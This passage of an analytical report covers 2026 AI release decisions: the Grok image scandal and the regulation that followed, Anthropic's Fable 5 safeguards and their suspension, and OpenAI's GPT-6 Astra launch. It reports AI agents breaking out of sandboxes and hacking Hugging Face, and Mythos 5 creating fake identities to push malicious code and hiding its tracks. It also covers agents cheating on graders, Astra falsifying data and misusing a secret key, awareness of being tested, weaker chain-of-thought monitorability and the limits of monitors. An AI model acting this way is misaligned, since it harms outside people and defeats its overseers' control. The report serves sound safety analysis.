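xAI described the problem as an "isolated" lapse and said it was urgently fixing its safeguards, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). "Isolated" is hard to reconcile with any of the counts. News reports also quoted apologies that Grok had generated, which The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* rightly criticised, because a chatbot's text is not evidence of what the company knew or intended. X said in January that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. When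 Reuters sent xAI its findings, the company replied "Legacy Media Lies".

### What regulators and courts have done

Governments in Asia acted first. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok around 11 January, and the Philippines also blocked it. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X announced new restrictions, and Indonesia has also lifted its block, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026). The blocks probably helped push X to act. But the Reuters tests suggest that officials relied too much on X's announcement. NHTSA, by contrast, checks separately whether a vehicle recall has worked.

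Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January and kept it open after X's repairs. It decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, then planned its own tests of Grok on X, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that in October the regulator narrowed the case to focus on illegal content. It had made no finding by then. It could fine the company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue.

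The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. It is investigating whether, before deploying Grok's functions, X assessed their risks and sent the Commission a report on them, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The case was still undecided in early December. In Canada, the privacy commissioner's preliminary view is that xAI may have broken the law by not building in proper safeguards from the start.

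In the United States, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI, and California ordered it on 16 January to stop generating explicit images of people without their consent. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI the same month over deepfakes of her. Lawsuits by states came much later. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November. New Mexico has sued both Musk and his companies, alleging that they ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). If New Mexico proves this, it will be stronger evidence that the company foresaw the harm than the press reports of May 2025 are. In May, SpaceX told investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, some of them about Grok.

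### The EU ban on nudification

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the wording. One clause covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in sexually explicit activities, unless the person has explicitly consented to that particular use. Another covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

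The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) lists three situations in which the ban applies. A company may not sell a system built to make such material, and nobody may use a system to make it. A company also may not put a general system on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent it from making such material. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of these measures.

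The rule about general systems makes the protection a legal condition of sale. A developer that launches an image editor without it breaks the law on the first day, even if nobody has misused the product yet and a patch is coming. The EU's Code of Practice lets each provider decide how much systemic risk is acceptable, but here legislators have decided which harm is unacceptable. Markéta Gregorová, a Member of the European Parliament, argued in Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* that the burden should be small for companies that already block these images.

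"Reasonable" is open to dispute, as is "sufficiently minimize" in OpenAI's framework. A standard that allowed no failures would probably exclude every image editor. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group, wanted the ban to cover only systems without adequate safeguards, partly to protect open-source developers. The words "intimate parts" may leave a bigger gap. On a plain reading, a picture of a woman in an opaque bikini shows neither intimate parts nor sexual activity, so many of the pictures Grok made in January might still be lawful under the ban. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

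Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new prohibition, since X already had a duty to assess and reduce Grok's risks, which the Commission has yet to enforce. The criticism of slow enforcement is fair, and many member states also lacked the powers to enforce the new ban when legislators were debating it. But the existing duty comes from the Digital Services Act, which covers platforms and search engines and so does not reach most standalone apps, as Tech Policy Press explained in *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*. The new ban applies to both Grok's account on X and its app, which the January repairs had changed least.

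## Claude Mythos and Fable 5: withheld, released with wide safeguards, suspended and restored

xAI gave Grok's image editor too few limits and tightened them after the harm. Anthropic took the opposite approach in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which it launched with limits that it knew were too broad and planned to narrow. Two months earlier, it had withheld a similar model from the public altogether.

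### The decision to withhold Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities (security flaws in software) and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of them). Such a model can help a company check its own products or help a criminal break into them. Anthropic said in the system card that it decided against general release because of the large increase in the model's capabilities. It gave the model only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, to defend important software. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card without offering the model commercially.

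Anthropic's scaling policy did not require it to withhold the model. The company did so because of a risk that its written rules did not treat as a reason to delay a launch.

Anthropic hoped to eventually offer the same level of ability to all users, but only once it had developed safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. Anthropic would judge for itself when it had met this release requirement.

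### One model in two forms

On 9 June, Anthropic released the same model under two names. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had the new safeguards. The Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which didn't have the cybersecurity safeguards. According to the security magazine CSO, Anthropic had announced about a week earlier that it was expanding the Glasswing programme to 150 organisations.

Fable 5's classifiers look for requests in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a rival. Anthropic included distillation because a rival could release the copied abilities without safeguards. When a classifier detects such a request, a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic staged the release by subject as well as by user. The FDA similarly lets the maker of a laboratory test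 hide the results it cannot yet support.

Anthropic offered several kinds of evidence that the safeguards were ready:

- Outside testers who could earn rewards for finding faults spent more than 1,000 hours on the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak.
- Specialist testing organisations had not found one for long tasks either, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.
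- One outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some of them using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none.

Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours of testing is weaker evidence than it sounds. If attackers were only as good as the testers, the rule of three would still allow as many as one universal jailbreak per 333 hours of trying, and a few hundred people could put in that much time in an afternoon. AISI's partial success is more informative because skilled people achieved it quickly. Anthropic aimed to make universal jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could detect and stop an attacker before large-scale use, but didn't claim they were impossible. To help it do this, it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic.

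### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately set the classifier threshold for Fable 5 low enough to block many probably harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. It calls these probably harmless requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the threshold reaches only material that Anthropic didn't consider very dangerous.

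After the launch, Anthropic published the categories it uses for cybersecurity requests.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk, with legitimate uses | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking into it | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk, with legitimate uses | Finding flaws that other available models can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
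| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, responding to an attack | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The case for a wide margin is that answering a dangerous request can do far more harm than needlessly sending a harmless one to the weaker model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of every 100,000 requests about security are dangerous. A narrow setting sends 95 of these to the weaker model along with 1,000 harmless requests, and a wide setting sends 99 along with 10,000. The wide setting therefore catches four more dangerous requests but switches 9,000 more harmless ones. It is the better choice if a dangerous answer does more than 2,250 times as much harm as a needless switch, and an attack that shuts down a hospital could easily do that much.

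Anthropic can also correct a needless block by retraining the classifier, but it can't undo a successful attack. The FDA's rule about safeguards would also let a developer put off fixing the false alarms until after launch. Anthropic thought the alternative was to delay general release by weeks or months.

Users still lose something in the meantime, because some harmless requests get weaker answers. Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but most of the burden fell on people who work in security or biology. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 sent his routine incident-response work to the weaker model. Anthropic itself lists such work as benign. A defender who gets a weaker answer may find a flaw after an attacker does, and improving the classifier later won't undo that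 delay.

### Suspended on 12 June

Fable 5 had been available for three days when the US government intervened. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told officials about the planned release several times and they had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report by its own researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

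On Friday the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", from both models, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model.

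The order did not mention American users, but they lost access too. Under US export rules, giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this would cover Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The report concerned Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5, so the defenders Anthropic had chosen lost access to it. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the episode as the first known US use of export controls of this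 kind. S&P Global (2026) reported that other agencies had not reviewed the controls, and that the official in charge of export controls told Congress in July that no such review was needed.

The hosted model was withdrawn very quickly, and most users could still use Opus 4.8 instead. The government had no equally quick way to judge whether the withdrawal was justified.

### How serious the bypass was

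Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the bypass led Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin and had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

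The government gave a very different account. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos 5's full cyber abilities. Axios' sources said Amazon had accessed parts of the model that threatened national security.

Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that the examples in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing that was hard to get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about what else the same method might have made possible, which may have been what worried officials. Anthropic retrained a classifier to recognise the reported technique, and it now blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. If the technique had given access to all of Mythos 5's abilities, such a narrow fix would have been a poor reason to lift the controls.

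Besides the repair, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick reports of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. These promises may have mattered as much as the classifier. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, which makes the original suspension harder to explain on technical grounds alone.

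The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so the first change to Fable 5's limits after launch made them cover more requests.

### A government framework that nobody outside can read

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and can help choose those partners. By its own terms, this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

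On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies agreed to it at a White House meeting. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) noted that the public and much of the industry still did not know the thresholds, which models were covered or who the trusted partners were. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell about it.

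The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The suspension makes this criticism persuasive, because officials had shown that they could take a model off the market within hours under a different law, which gives developers a strong reason to volunteer. An early government test might have found the bypass before launch. But a small developer can't prepare for a threshold it isn't allowed to see, whereas a device maker can read the FDA's guidance on the evidence it needs before approval.

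On 26 June, the think tank CNAS (2026) called for a standing government process to collect reports of jailbreaks, assess their severity and respond in proportion. Such a process would have been useful two weeks earlier, when the two sides had no agreed way to describe what Amazon had found.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic proposed its own scale on 30 June and published a fuller draft shortly after Fable 5 returned. It was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale rates a jailbreak on four criteria.

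| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for a single vulnerability | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of use in an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Ease of discovery | It takes months of specialist work, or the finder keeps it confidential | Anyone can find it online |

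The sum of the scores gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example when the developer has no quick repair, but they cannot lower it. The scale therefore partly accounts for how long users and outsiders would be exposed.

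Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could, it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

Going by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that bypass would probably also score 0, because other models could do the same. Anthropic proposed a standard that makes its own disputed case look minor. The criterion is still sensible, because a jailbreak does little damage if it gives attackers only what they already have. But the score depends on how careless other developers are. If several companies released models that could write dangerous exploits, a jailbreak that got the same help from Fable 5 would drop to level 0, even though the exploits would be as harmful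 as before. OpenAI's clause about lowering its requirements when a rival does has the same weakness.

Anthropic seems to be using the scale, or at least its vocabulary. When it released Fable 5's successor later in the year, it reported no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak". In June it had reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The newer claim may be easier to meet, because a universal jailbreak that is hard to find and use might not count as critical. Little public evidence suggests that other developers have adopted the scale.

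Anthropic also opened a channel for outsiders to report jailbreaks of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praised it because anyone can submit a finding without signing a secrecy agreement, and can publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. But the channel pays nothing and doesn't cover jailbreaks for biological or chemical weapons. Most other developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes entirely.

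### How the limits have narrowed

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic thought the model could give a weapons maker significant help, and that skilled attackers could disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. For instance, developing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

The repair took about two months. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, used them to make new training data and retrained the classifier. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that the update had reduced biology-related switches to a less capable model by about 85 percent in tests. Users could now ask about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally blocked dangerous requests, but the announcement gives no figure for how many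 it misses, so readers can't tell whether the update weakened protection.

Professional biologists benefited much less, because Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, by then Opus 5. They could not use Fable 5 for research or drug development. Anthropic had reported at launch that its own protein specialists did parts of drug design about ten times as fast with Mythos 5. Outside researchers lost access in the field where Anthropic expected the greatest benefits.

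Anthropic relaxed the cybersecurity limits in Fable 5.1, letting people use the model to find vulnerabilities but still not to write exploits or test a network by breaking into it. *Made with Fable 5.1* reported about 60 percent fewer interventions per session in Anthropic's coding tool, partly because of this change. By then Anthropic had enrolled the first life scientists in a programme that gives approved researchers access to Mythos 5.1's biology abilities. Only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at that point.

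Anthropic also relaxed its monitoring. It built a system that lets business customers keep their own records while Anthropic still detects misuse, and planned to introduce it in phases. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the models without any data retention. This is harder to defend than narrowing a classifier, because in June Anthropic had justified the 30-day retention rule as a way to catch new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. Some customers were now covered by neither that rule nor the new system.

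### Mythos 5 attacks a real software project

The classifiers protect against misuse but not against misconduct by the model itself. Before launch, Anthropic ran an automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping them do harm. The company rated Mythos 5's level of such behaviour as low and similar to Opus 4.8's.

Seven weeks later, AISI was testing how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left the models connected to the internet to measure the most they could do. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. They stopped all the runs within an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

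AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), although most of the actions were part of one sustained effort. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in a single run.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. In another case, an agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used.

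AISI accepted part of the blame. Mistakes in some instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve by the intended route, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. When it published the report, AISI could not yet tell when Mythos 5 had understood that its actions affected real people, or how likely such behaviour was in other conditions. Even so, it called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

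The low rating before launch could have been accurate for the situations Anthropic tested, but it was a poor guide to this one, which combined a very hard task, long independent work and several agents. In its announcement of Fable 5.1, Anthropic acknowledged that its automated assessment gave it less visibility into very long tasks and settings with several agents, and that it wanted to test more impossible tasks. The rating was also partly a comparison with Opus 4.8, a weaker model. If two models misbehave equally often, the one that can write better exploits and deceive people more convincingly will do more damage.

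Anthropic had some warning. A passage of the April system card, quoted in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, described the earlier model as exceptionally reliable but reported rare cases in which it took reckless measures to complete a difficult task. Because the model was so reliable, Anthropic had given it more freedom and less supervision. A developer that approves a release based on an average rating of misconduct also needs to consider how bad the worst cases could be.

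Anthropic reported that four similar incidents had occurred in its own testing. In each, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration connected it to the open internet. As in AISI's test, the models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions.

The public version of Fable 5 would probably have behaved better in AISI's challenge, because its classifiers are meant to block writing and delivering malicious code. They aren't meant to catch deception without malware, so they might not have stopped the fake identities. Glasswing partners, who use Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards, have to rely more on the model's behavior and on their control over what it can access.

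In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was significantly less likely than Mythos 5 to try to use resources outside the test environment when given an impossible task, though it sometimes still got around requirements for human approval. Anthropic tested fewer impossible tasks than it wanted to, so the improvement may not hold for other impossible tasks.

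## GPT-6 Astra: releasing a model rated Critical for cyberattack

Two weeks before Mythos 5 attacked a public software project, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing for release, was not involved. But in August OpenAI found that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattack, which none of its earlier models had reached, and had to decide what such a model needed before public release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's other statements give the following sequence.

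| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | During training, agents begin leaving messages for one another and reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents misusing an internal service, but they advise that the test can continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the service, takes it offline, makes repairs and resumes testing |
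| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, informs Hugging Face and makes its own role public |
| Following weeks | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out a Critical rating for Astra |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had held back for longer |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms the rating and judges Astra's safeguards sufficient |
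| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |
| 29 September | OpenAI launches Dots, always-on agents that run on Astra |

### A break-in before any public release

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of problems that measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Each agent was supposed to work in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI had left off its product safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, was also involved.

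Many of the tasks may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Agents that were stuck got out to the internet to look for answers, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and used them to get further into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but carried on because they wrongly expected the grading software to reject it.

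OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from the staff of METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, work at its offices for six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They produced a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), about 1,200 agents were involved, and within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym problem.

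OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI had also launched the flattering GPT-4o update despite a warning from its testers.

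METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* described this kind of danger in January 2025. It argued that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, where the main risk is to the customer. But before a powerful AI model is launched, thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, or agents may pursue goals nobody gave them. METR added that a developer can end the risks of public access by closing it, but the risk of theft remains as long as the weights exist. It recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

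The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence for METR's argument, because even the best launch test would have come too late. By then, the incident was also hard to dismiss as a one-off. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge.

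Internal use can be riskier than public use of the same model if the safeguards are off. When OpenAI later tested how readily a model attacked the systems around it, running the model with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could cut the rate of attacks more than a hundredfold. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But it had improved some of its detection methods by studying this incident, so a different kind of attack might be harder to catch.

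### The pauses and the Critical rating

After the incident, OpenAI stopped research runs whose models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and restarted them one by one under tighter controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models meant for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had never before paused AI development over safety.

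When OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating on 7 August, it extended its monitoring to everything Astra did with tools inside the company. The monitors used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity they monitored. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity. Astra also had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, and they could use it only in restricted ways at first. OpenAI therefore treated internal use as a release with its own requirements, as METR had recommended.

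OpenAI's framework promises a halt at the Critical level, but the company paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might still be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. To its credit, OpenAI acted before it had confirmed the rating. But it announced the confirmed rating and its judgment that the safeguards were sufficient in the same post, two days before launch, so outsiders had almost no time to question either.

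The rating seems well founded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. That version of the browser turned out to lack some protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

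Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 problems involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of tests used different targets, so both results can be right. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading and rated the model Critical.

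### What had to be true before launch

OpenAI set two conditions for releasing a model this capable. Its safeguards had to robustly prevent people from using Astra to attack well-protected systems. They also had to prevent serious harm from Astra acting without permission, mainly through good alignment and secondarily through monitoring that could stop it. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on some of the tests, none of which included the full set of safeguards that users encounter.

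| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused cyber requests written to get past its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked planted targets while stuck on a hacking problem | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around an access restriction in office work | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misconduct flagged in 54,218 replayed coding tasks | 73 flags | 34 flags |

The first row is the main published evidence about misuse. OpenAI told other AI models to write requests that would get past earlier GPT models, so Sol's score was bound to be low, and the gap between the two models is probably larger than it would be with fresh attacks. OpenAI tried to reduce this problem by taking half the requests from an attacker model that it had not used to train Astra.

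A refusal rate of 91.5 percent would be poor protection by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and attackers learn from their failures. They also face classifiers that check the conversation, and OpenAI can restrict or ban their accounts. So the condition depends on the whole set of safeguards, for which there is less published evidence.

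Four private companies attacked the complete system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover both what a jailbreak unlocks and how much it degrades the model's abilities. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, so the company added protections against them and continued testing. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will always exist and, like Anthropic, aims to make them slow and expensive to find. It therefore launched Astra expecting to repair some defences later.

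### Zero attacks in one test and sixty in another

OpenAI tried to recreate the conditions of the Hugging Face incident in the test with planted targets. It took the hardest ExploitGym problems and added an easier way to reach an answer, through nearby systems that the model had no permission to attack. Sol attacked those systems in more than half of the runs. Astra never attacked them, and it solved 1.3 percent of the problems legitimately. OpenAI had not trained Astra on copies of this test, though it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

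This is good evidence that Astra is less likely than Sol to cheat in this way, but much weaker evidence about rare failures. By the rule of three, 300 runs without an attack would still be compatible with an attack rate of 1 percent, and the public gives a popular model far more than 300 tasks a day. The test also covered only two planted services, as OpenAI acknowledged.

Mythos 5 had attacked outsiders in AISI's own test, and AISI gave Astra a different version of the problem. In the simulation, Astra faced a difficult hacking challenge where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outsiders in 60 of 499 runs. Some closely resembled what Mythos 5 had done, including creating fake identities to get harmful code accepted. When the instructions ruled out internet access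 more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500.

Astra's zero in OpenAI's test therefore depended heavily on the situation. Explicit limits made the behaviour about thirty times rarer, which is encouraging for developers who can write those limits into a product, but ordinary users often leave them out. However, AISI noted that Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets it has identified as fake, the result matters much less. AISI was running more experiments on this when Astra launched.

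The same difficulty affects reassuring results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one exercise, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in about half of the samples at the highest setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way.

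OpenAI's replay of 54,218 past coding tasks came closer to normal work. Astra received 34 serious flags, about half as many as Sol, but some of its actions were worrying. In one case, a user asked it to look into duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read messages. At Astra's rate of 0.063 percent, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. Employees' coding tasks differ from what the public asks for, so the rate in public use could be higher or lower.

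OpenAI added monitoring of Astra's tool use in its public products partly for this reason. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a session. It runs alongside the agent without delaying each step, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes. For some requests from software developers, it can send an alert but cannot stop the session.

### What OpenAI left until later

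OpenAI knowingly launched Astra with safeguards that would interrupt legitimate work, as Anthropic had with Fable 5. It warned that checks might slow, pause or stop harmless tasks, including long ones unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, might be able to review a paused task and continue. A task running through a developer's own software would simply stop. OpenAI planned to adjust the safeguards as it learned how often they interrupted legitimate work.

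It also postponed wider access for people who defend computer systems. A small group of testers got the advanced cybersecurity abilities first, and others were to get them later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders. Defenders write proof-of-concept exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests for these exploits with the standard safeguards and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue.

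The trade-off is similar but smaller in biology. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that the protected version of Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for Sol. It allowed 95.3 percent of harmless requests, down from 99 percent. As with Fable 5, OpenAI can correct needless refusals later, but defenders may fall behind attackers while they wait for access.

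### The property that got worse

Before answering, Astra writes out some of its reasoning, known as its chain of thought. Developers use other AI systems to check this text for signs of misconduct. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called such monitoring a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the paper asked developers to measure how well monitoring works, publish the results and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the paper.

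OpenAI measured this property, monitorability, in detail and reported that it had fallen substantially. Astra tends to write down less of its reasoning, leaves out more of the evidence a monitor needs, and has more control over what it writes. AISI found that it can also do much more without written reasoning. Under that condition, Astra could solve half of the competition maths problems at a difficulty of about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

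Monitorability is an awkward property to leave for later, because OpenAI relies on it to notice other faults. It also affects the evidence gathered before launch. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra deliberately doing badly on capability tests. It had no sign that Astra was doing so of its own accord, but its finding that Astra was below the Critical threshold for biology depends on such tests.

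OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) and the system card give several reasons for releasing Astra anyway:

- OpenAI regards alignment as the main protection in a public release and monitoring as an extra layer, and Astra did better than Sol on most alignment tests.
- The most worrying results came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection.
- Monitors that see the model's actions as well as its reasoning still caught most of the highly destructive behaviour in its tests.
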